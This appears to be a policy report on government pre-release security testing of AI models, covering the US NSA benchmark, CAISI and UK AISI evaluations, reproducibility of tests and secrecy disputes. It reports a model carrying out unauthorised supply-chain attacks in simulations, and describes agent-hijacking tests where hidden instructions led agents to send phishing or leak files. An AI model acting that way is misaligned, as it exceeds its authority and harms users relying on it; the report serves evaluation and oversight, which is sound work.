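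The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to partners, though press reports often described it as the 30 days before public release. If a developer gave banks and utilities access to a model a month before its public launch, the government could start testing it two months before that launch.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Hours before a planned signing in May, Trump rejected an earlier draft's 90-day window, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

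Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued that a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA applies it using a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. This is a fair description for a model already on sale, but before release the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation to run the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

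The label marks a model as dangerous, but the order also directs CISA's parent department to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A model that is good at finding weaknesses can also help system owners fix them.

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, and that even the rules for choosing trusted partners remained unclear to outsiders. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS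 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The NSA decides whether a model is too good at hacking, but it also wants to use that skill itself. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that access could mean using a model through the company's service, installing a copy inside government, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. The agency was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba did not name any participating company, and his remarks did not establish that developers had begun supplying models under the framework.

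The new channel leaves much of the testing to the older one. Its benchmark covers hacking but not chemical or biological weapons, and the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, while NIST describes CAISSI as leading unclassified evaluations. It is uncertain how much of that work the public will see. *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent by Senator Budd's office in June, cites reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

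### Britain's institute

UK AISI also works with developers by agreement. The aim is to help governments understand AI's risks and help companies strengthen their security, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. UK AISI's interests are broader than those of the two American channels.

| | NSA's benchmark | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; agent hijacking; foreign models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; safeguards; unsanctioned behaviour; influence on people |
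| Access before release | Voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| What outsiders can see | Benchmark and threshold are classified | Some assessments and guidance | Frequent reports and open-source tools |

British researchers have tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and how well chatbots persuade people. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. This work addresses harm from the system itself, which a benchmark of hacking skill would miss.

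UK AISI tests hacking ability with narrow tasks, which cover particular skills at four levels of difficulty, and with cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. A model might do well on the narrow tasks and still fail on a range. The institute has also found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, so a low score can mean that the testers stopped the agent too soon.

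Since April 2024 the institute has given away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests. Another government with the same tasks and settings can use it to run a test in the same way. The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by the end of the year they had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release.

### One procedure for Kimi K3

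In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after its release and shortly before Moonshot planned to make the model's weights public. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers record how far the model gets towards an attack that would let an intruder run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved such an attack, while the most capable models achieved one for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier.

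The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 44%.

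The testers let each model process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) and counted the same steps for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They treated safeguards differently, switching off the system-level ones on the closed American models because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison of ability still looks fair. The comparison is less reliable for judging which model would help a criminal most, because the public gets the American models with safeguards on.

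The testers placed the models on one scale, even though not all had done the same tasks, using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On this assessment's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a success rate of about 91%. Kimi K3's overall score was based only on ExploitBench, so it had a wider margin of error than the others.

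Agencies in both countries could use this result without reconciling two sets of methods. The result is weaker evidence that the procedure is repeatable, because the joint report does not separate the two bodies' work. To show repeatability, each body would have to run the same tests independently and compare results. UK AISI planned a further assessment with its own narrow tasks and ranges once Moonshot released the weights.

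### What these tests leave out

None of this work uses the benefits agency's own installation. The closest is CAISI's environment for testing agent hijacking, which imitates Google's office software and contains thousands of invented files. A test there could show that a model tends to obey instructions hidden in a document, but not whether the agency's scanner passes on pale grey text, whether the assistant is allowed to change bank details, or whether a clerk who approves 300 changes a day would notice a wrong one.

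The agency may also be running a different system from the one the national testers examined. Testers often remove a model's safeguards, while a contractor adds its own instructions, filters and tools. A contractor might also choose a small, cheap model that no national body has tested, or retrain an open-weight model on old case files. The flaws in OpenAI's agent affected that particular product, so an agency that builds its own agent around the same model could avoid them and introduce others.

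Hacking scores have a similar limit. The range used to test Kimi K3 had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. A model that completes it could still fail against an agency with good monitoring, or get into another agency's network quickly if, for example, an administrator had left a default password in place.

Testers share many of their findings with developers in confidence, so even the relevant ones may not reach the agency. If the agency knew that its model was easy to hijack, it could begin its own testing with hostile letters and withhold access to bank details until the assistant passed.

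## What goes wrong when each body tests in its own way?

Two bodies can test the same AI system honestly and get different results. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public benchmark of school maths problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test.

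The teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They found that they had used different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number. Once they aligned these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

The teams deliberately used different prompts on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British team used basic instructions with no examples and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning its instructions to the test, and got 82.7.

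These tests involved no attacker and mostly had clear right answers. A security test leaves more choices to the tester. The table gives a hypothetical example in which a benefits agency and a tax authority have bought the same letter-reading assistant.

| What differs | Benefits agency | Tax authority | Possible effect on the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tests in March | Tests after an update in May | A weakness appears or vanishes |
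| Safeguards | Leaves the supplier's filters on | Switches them off | "Refuses to write a scam email" against "writes a good one" |
| Scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) | Tools that only read files | Tools that also edit them | A leaked file against a stolen payment |
| Attempts allowed | One per letter | 25 per letter | A 5% success rate against 72% |
| Computing budget | Stops its attack program after an hour | Runs it for a day | Few attacks found against many |
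| Attack set | Old, public attacks | New ones written for this model | Looks secure against looks weak |
| Grader | Another language model | Experienced clerks | Different verdicts on the same log |
| Contamination | Letters the supplier has seen | Fresh letters | An inflated score against a realistic one |

Even "the same model" can be ambiguous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the institutes' network is now called, warns that hosting companies may serve one model with materially different capabilities, for example because they compress it to save money. It adds that training on a benchmark's format can raise a score even if the model never saw the questions, a form of contamination that sequestered data helps to reduce.

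The choice of attacks can matter more than anything else in the table. When CAISI and UK AISI wrote new hijacking attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. CAISI's staff had also spent several days fixing bugs in the AgentDojo benchmark and adding tests for three dangers it did not cover: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently obeyed in all three cases, which a tester using the original benchmark would have missed.

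### What happened when nine bodies tested together

The network has since run two larger exercises with testing bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants were more interested in the testing methods than in the models' scores.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language with the same settings and the same language model as judge, and people who knew each language then marked the answers. The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu answers, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted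 it.

Identical questions did not always test the same thing. Canada's team pointed out that one prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an offence in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the next exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on hacking. For fraud and leaks, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models served as judges. One disagreed with human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judge models classed the request as harmless.

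On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. The judges tended to be too lenient, so a body that relied on them alone could have reported much higher scores than one that had people read the logs.

An agent can also score well on a security test because it lacks skill. Both agents resisted hidden instructions in Farsi better than in English, but Canada's team suspected that this was because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. If so, a more capable model could be less safe in that language.

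For the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's team tested two other agents on puzzles from two benchmarks, InterCode and Cybench. They agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools and the same degree of randomness in the model's output. Then they changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. One agent solved about 67% of the InterCode puzzles and about 10% of the Cybench ones. More randomness made one agent perform worse and made little difference to the other.

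Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. When the agents lost their tool for running Python programs, they found other ways to run them, but on InterCode this multiplied one agent's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. A tester with a smaller token budget might have concluded that the agents could not complete the tasks.

Doubling the token budget to 5 million brought almost no extra successes with earlier models. But UK AISI found that since November 2025 the leading models have been able to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tests. Two bodies that kept their 2025 budgets could agree with each other and both underestimate what a new model can do.

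The tests themselves also had faults. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers, such as missing files, in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four out of ten attempts.

### What one attempt, or sixty, can prove

If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it once per letter will report a success rate of about 5%. A tester who tries it 25 times on each letter, and counts the letter as successful if any attempt works, will report 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. Specialists call the measure with repeated attempts pass@*k*. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates of this kind are the main statistics UK AISI reports from its pre-release model tests.

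Two testers can get different results by chance even if they use identical methods. If both try the attack with the 5% success rate 20 times, each has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. There is therefore a 46% chance that one reports no successes while the other reports at least one.

A clean result needs a margin of error too. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound, because a system with a higher failure rate would produce *n* clean runs less than one time in twenty. Sixty clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 5%. The last column below shows what a fraudster with 25 attempts could achieve if the true rate equalled this bound.

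| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that at least one of 25 attacks works at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 5% | 71% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Few human red-teamers could make 3,000 attempts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that the institute's red-teaming usually covered each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort. One session can include many different approaches, so it is worth more than the table's first row suggests. It is a good way to find a flaw, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that flaw would cause harm.

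### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts applies when every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects the others. Suppose instead that one trap letter in twenty always fools the assistant and the other nineteen never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but a fraudster who picks one of these letters at random and sends it 25 times has only a 5% chance of success, rather than the 72% the formula gives. For the same reason, sixty clean runs with one letter provide little evidence about how the assistant will handle any other letter.

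CAISI's results for repeated attacks lie between these extremes. Its five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. Hypothetical single-attempt rates of 90%, 90%, 80%, 25% and 0% would produce both averages, because attacks would almost always succeed within 25 attempts on four tasks and never on the fifth. An agency that applied the formula to the 57% average would wrongly conclude that a persistent attacker could achieve all five, and would not learn which one the agent resisted.

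Attackers also learn, so a fraudster who rewrites the letter after every failure has a better chance each time, but gets fewer attempts if the agency blocks suspicious senders. A fault in the test can spoil every attempt in the same way. In the network's hacking tests, each agent failed the same InterCode puzzle in all ten of its attempts, and the log showed that the test computer could not download a file the puzzle needed. The twenty failures are strong evidence that the test was broken, so they provide almost no evidence about the agents.

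### Knowing when to stop

Testers usually fix the number of runs in advance. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that a fixed number either wastes computing power or makes the result unreliable, depending on what the tester wants to know.

UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that determines when to stop each part of a test while the test is running. It repeatedly calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true score probably lies, for single tasks and for groups of tasks. It stops a part of the test when the interval is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. Otherwise, that part runs to its planned end. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. It also records the reason for every stop,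 so another body can check the decision.

The validation in *Knowing When to Stop* used 200 questions with ten repeats each. Across nine settings, the tool cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% and led to the same overall conclusions. UK AISI acknowledges that the tool would save less on a test with fewer planned runs. The trials also used public benchmarks in subjects such as maths, science and writing, where nobody was trying to make the model fail. An agency worried about hijacking would have to choose its precision target carefully, because a precise average can still hide one letter that hijacks the model every time. The tool also cannot find attacks that are missing from the test.

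### What the testers agreed in 2026

The network published its first points of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members want testers to say in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each test separately and include margins of error. They also want the main findings to make sense to non-specialists.

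In July the International Network turned this into detailed guidance on automated tests. Testers should record the model's version, its hosting company, the exact test code and all the settings. They should also state whether safeguards were on, keep full logs, and check any automatic grader against human marks on a sample. With such records, the three institutes could have found out much sooner why their maths scores differed.

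The guidance also tells testers to divide the questions into three sets: a handful to explore how the model behaves, typically 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Adjusting a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes", because the prompt may suit only those questions. CAISI avoided this in its hijacking experiment by trying its new attacks on tasks it had held back.

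But the guidance excludes red-teaming and does not cover the problems specific to testing agents, such as designing the scaffold, and the benefits assistant needs both kinds of test. Members also left open how flexible report templates should be and how to test a whole system instead of a model. Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing systems, and the members planned to agree on practices for agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until they do, the benefits agency and the tax authority could both follow the guidance and still run hijacking tests whose results can't be compared.

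### What the differences cost

Reconciling results from different testers takes work. In the 2024 exercise, experts from three institutes met weekly to coordinate tests of one model on three public benchmarks, and they still had to debug one another's code. The teams were friendly and had full access to each other's logs. Two agencies with separate contractors would probably find it harder to reconcile their results.

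There is also good evidence that agencies struggle to reuse results. The International Network warns that without a record of the version and settings, test logs may become impossible to interpret or reproduce. GAO found gaps in how large US agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases, which suggests that many results never reach another agency.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the total cost of repeated work, but UK AISI's time estimates from 2024 give some idea of the scale. A light, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and the most thorough round took several weeks. If ten agencies each ran a light round on the same assistant, they would spend a total of 10 to 20 weeks of team time, and the supplier would have to answer ten sets of questions. Some of that work is necessary, because only the benefits agency can test its own permissions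 and case files. But the ten agencies would not each need to test whether the underlying model follows instructions written in pale grey text.

In a brief, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quotes CAISI as saying that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today" in government. The institute blames fear of vulnerabilities and a risk-averse culture. Better evidence from other agencies might ease those fears, but neither statement shows that inconsistent testing caused them.

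The worry that agencies will choose weak tests because they are easier to pass also rests on reasoning rather than observed cases, though simple arithmetic supports it. An assistant that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing sixty. An official with a backlog and no required number of runs has a reason to choose ten. If five agencies each make ten runs, there is a 99% chance that at least one will see no failures, and the supplier can then show that result to a sixth agency. This can happen without any agency cheating, but American agencies publish too little about their tests for outsiders to know whether it does.

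### The case for testing differently

Using different tests has advantages. If every agency had relied on AgentDojo's standard attacks, they would all have missed the far stronger ones that CAISI and UK AISI devised. The hundreds of people in Gray Swan's competition successfully attacked every model they targeted. UK AISI argued in 2024 that evaluators gain a great deal from approaching the same risks from several angles. NIST researchers wrote in an undated draft that they did not believe any single method could meaningfully measure all of AI.

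If each test has a 50% chance of catching a certain flaw, three independent tests would together catch it 87.5% of the time. Three agencies running the same test might still catch it only half the time, however carefully they worked. Real tests overlap, so variety usually helps less than this. In the competition, CAISI and its partners found families of "universal" attacks that often worked across different models and situations, and separate teams could easily spend their time rediscovering them.

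Independent teams can also expose mistakes in a test. If only Singapore's institute had tested Llama on the maths problems, nobody would have had much reason to doubt the model's 89.9% score.

But these benefits come from differences in attacks, languages and people. Failing to record the model version or setting a different limit on answer length catches no flaws and makes real disagreements harder to explain. The benefits agency and the tax authority could agree on the scoring, the number of attempts, the records and a common set of letters, and then each spend a few days inventing its own attacks. To benefit from each other's attacks, they would have to share the letters that worked, which would also be the most useful ones to a fraudster.

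## What does secrecy about testing protect, and what does it cost?

A test has at least five parts that can be disclosed or kept secret separately: the test items, the method, the threshold that separates one verdict from another, the results, and the list of models. People often argue about secrecy as though all of these must be hidden or revealed together. The benefits agency could publish how it tested without publishing the letters that fooled its assistant, and it could still send those letters to the tax authority.

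The reasons for secrecy differ between parts of an evaluation. A fraudster could copy a trap letter word for word, but would gain little from learning that the testers tried each one 25 times. A developer could learn from a threshold how well a model can score before officials take an interest. Results may reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. The list of models could expose a product its developer has not announced, but this reason for secrecy ends when the product launches.

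### The American dispute of 2026

In 2026 the US government withheld some of each, along with the rules of its new testing programme. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. They were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

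In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's new role, but he pointed out that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid models with serious security flaws.

The framework for developers, which came next, was unclassified but unpublished, while the benchmark and its thresholds were classified, according to a 3 August report, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose word "baffling" appears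 in that title, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In August, Congress also began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

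Companies had reasons to cooperate even though the programme was voluntary. Forlini noted that in June the government had effectively taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That claim goes further than the order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but the June export controls show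 that officials have other ways to hold a model back.

Within two weeks, the White House science office released the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and agreed with the government on producing documents. But on 30 October the government declined to hand over the key ones, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

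The fullest account of that refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

| Withheld records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal communications |
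| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to classified information. If Constantin was right in August that the framework was unclassified, officials must have classified at least part of it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

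### What the centre went on publishing

The centre still publishes some of its research, so the Associated Press story on ABC News on 8 November was too broad in describing it as having stopped. On 23 July NIST published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, with margins of error. According to NIST, the centre's later publications include one on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

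The centre has continued to publish on methods and on Chinese models, so the pause seems to have mainly affected reports about American models. Part of that pattern might have appeared without any instruction, because anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model, while American developers share unreleased models in confidence.

The Kimi K3 report omits the names of the American models used for comparison. They averaged 76.2% on the exploit test, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These figures show that the American models were well ahead, but they don't help a hospital that wants to know which of two American models is more dangerous if misused.

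### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items, because published items can end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the tasks in a hacking test without having seen them, but half of the tasks were in its training data and it remembers all of those solutions. It will score 65%, because it will solve all of the half it remembers and 30% of the rest. A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could instead train its model to fail the tasks it recognised, lowering its score from 30% to 15%.

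Publishing a working attack carries a more direct risk. In the Gray Swan competition, some attacks worked across many models, so releasing one could endanger agencies that took no part in the test. The developer also needs time to respond. Anyone who had the universal jailbreak for Claude could have used it until Anthropic finished restructuring its safeguards. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

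Secrecy also protects developers' willingness to share. OpenAI would probably not have given UK AISI its safeguard prototypes if the institute had planned to publish them. The US government makes a similar argument for keeping the names of its trusted partners secret, saying they come from developers' confidential customer lists. Developers provide all of this access voluntarily, so a testing body that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model.

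This last argument is hard to weigh because nobody can observe what developers would have shared under different rules. Britain's experience suggests that testers can publish a good deal without losing access. UK AISI, for example, named GPT-6 Astra when it reported on the model's unauthorised attacks in simulations. But the institute may be holding back whatever developers would not tolerate it publishing.

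### What outsiders lose

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The three institutes whose maths scores differed had to share code and logs to find out why. The NSA's benchmark could contain similar faults, and only people with security clearances could look for them. A fault that lowered scores could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

The executive order adds to this problem by having the NSA help set the standard and its director decide which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors, and proposes independent assessors. The NSA shares the design work with the Treasury and CISA, but it has an interest in the outcome because it wants the most capable models for its own work, and labelling a model as exceeding the standard leads to a request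 for early access. There is no public evidence that this interest has affected a decision, but there probably wouldn't be any if it had, because the benchmark and the assessments are classified.

Secrecy also harms buyers. Hickok points out that many cybersecurity professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know what the tests found, and that some of the developers' own staff may not know either, for lack of a clearance. The official who signs for the benefits assistant will not know either. If the NSA had found that the underlying model was exceptionally good at breaking into networks, the official might want to keep it away from the agency's internal systems, but would have no way of knowing about the finding.

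Secrecy about the trusted partners may be unfair to their competitors. Suppose one of two rival banks gets a powerful model a month early and uses it to find holes in its own defences. The other bank cannot check whether it met the criteria, because the government has not published any. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Congress has limited means of checking, since Hickok found no requirement in the order for unclassified summaries to lawmakers and no role for GAO.

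The testing centre at NIST has raised similar worries. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that somebody could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Regular publication would make a sudden gap or a change of method visible, though it would not prevent such interference.

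The same story contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a US government agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The contrast supports publishing results more strongly than it supports publishing test items. A carmaker that knows which part of the car will hit the wall can strengthen that part, making the car safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that trains a model on published questions may raise its score without improving anything else.

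### A public tier, and the comparison with cryptography

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs Axiomatic AI, wants both classified and public testing. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls the classified benchmark "a good first step" and proposes that CAISI also publish a public tier of evaluations. Engineers working alongside the developers' own teams would build the tests. The results would cover what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

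Federal purchasing would give the public tier its force, because agencies could require suppliers to provide evidence of which constraints had been checked, by what method and with what margin of error. Taylor would begin with a few trial purchases. His precedent is FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data). NIST has run a validation programme for these modules since 1995, and Taylor credits the programme with creating a market for trustworthy ones.

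Taylor rejects the objection that publication shows adversaries what to evade, arguing that cryptographers settled the matter decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and NIST used a public process to choose its newest ones, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

Comparing a security test to a cipher works for some parts of the test and not for others. Cryptographers design a cipher to remain secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker trying a trillion a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all, and knowing the design does not shorten that search unless the design has a flaw. Publishing the design lets experts everywhere look for flaws, and people trust the cipher because those experts have failed to find a serious one.

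A supplier that obtains a test's two hundred trap letters can add a filter that recognises only those letters. Its assistant will then get a perfect score while remaining easy to fool. If the letters are like a cryptographic key and the test procedure is like the cipher, cryptography supports keeping the letters secret as strongly as it supports publishing the procedure. Publishing the procedure could also let outsiders correct it. CAISI was able to find and fix bugs in AgentDojo because it was open source.

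Test items make poor keys, though. A computer can replace a leaked key in a fraction of a second, but experts need days or weeks to replace two hundred good letters. Using the items can also expose them, because the developer could record any questions that testers send to a model on its servers. A testbed would therefore need a steady supply of new items even if its staff never leaked any.

The purchasing precedent has a similar limit. A cipher has one correct output for each input and key, so a laboratory can generate as many new test cases as it likes, with known answers. No formula generates every letter a fraudster might write, so a pass on a hijacking test is much weaker evidence than a certificate showing that a module encrypts correctly. Taylor's demand for a margin of error helps, provided buyers remember that it covers only the kinds of attack in the test.

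Taylor would start the public tier with biodefence, child safety and labels showing where synthetic media came from, because NIST's consortium already has groups working on them. The labels look like the easiest of the three. In biodefence, the test questions may be dangerous to publish, so the public tier there would have to be mostly methods and summaries.

### What testers could publish at little risk

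A workable approach would be to publish something about all five parts of a test and withhold the details that would help an attacker or spoil the test.

| Part of the test | Could be public | Better kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A few examples, and items no longer in use | The current set |
| Method | Scope, number of attempts, computing budget, safeguards on or off, how graders decide | Attack techniques that still work |
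| Threshold | A description of the ability or failure that counts | For dangerous abilities, the exact tasks behind the score |
| Results | Pass or fail by category, with margins of error | Which items succeeded, and unfixed weaknesses |
| Models | Name and version after release | Unannounced models |

NIST already publishes the specifications of each task in its AITE testbed but hides the data, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) calls "blind data". Similarly, in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with public findings and a separate classified annex.

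Results need the most care. Publishing a pass or fail for each of four categories gives an attacker very little, whereas publishing the outcomes for two hundred letters would show exactly which ones to send. But a fraudster can learn what to target from even a single "fail" for changes to bank details. Testers could tell affected agencies at once and wait to inform the public until the supplier has had time to fix the problem. They would need to set a deadline for publication, because otherwise a supplier could keep the failure secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days.

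Thresholds are less sensitive than they look, as long as the test tasks stay secret. A developer that knew the NSA's threshold was, say, 60% could not tell how close its model was without the tasks, unless it submitted repeated versions. Testers would therefore have to limit submissions. For a product that agencies buy, the pass mark should be public anyway, because suppliers need to know what to aim for.

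Protect Democracy is suing for the release of a framework, not a test. Rules on who can become a trusted partner, how long a review lasts and how a developer can dispute a label would not expose any test items. Some of the seven pages may still describe sensitive methods. But the government maintains that it cannot separate out anything fit for release, even though one provision is already public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models once they are released. It is difficult to see how disclosing that provision could damage national security, although the government could still try to withhold it as a privileged communication.

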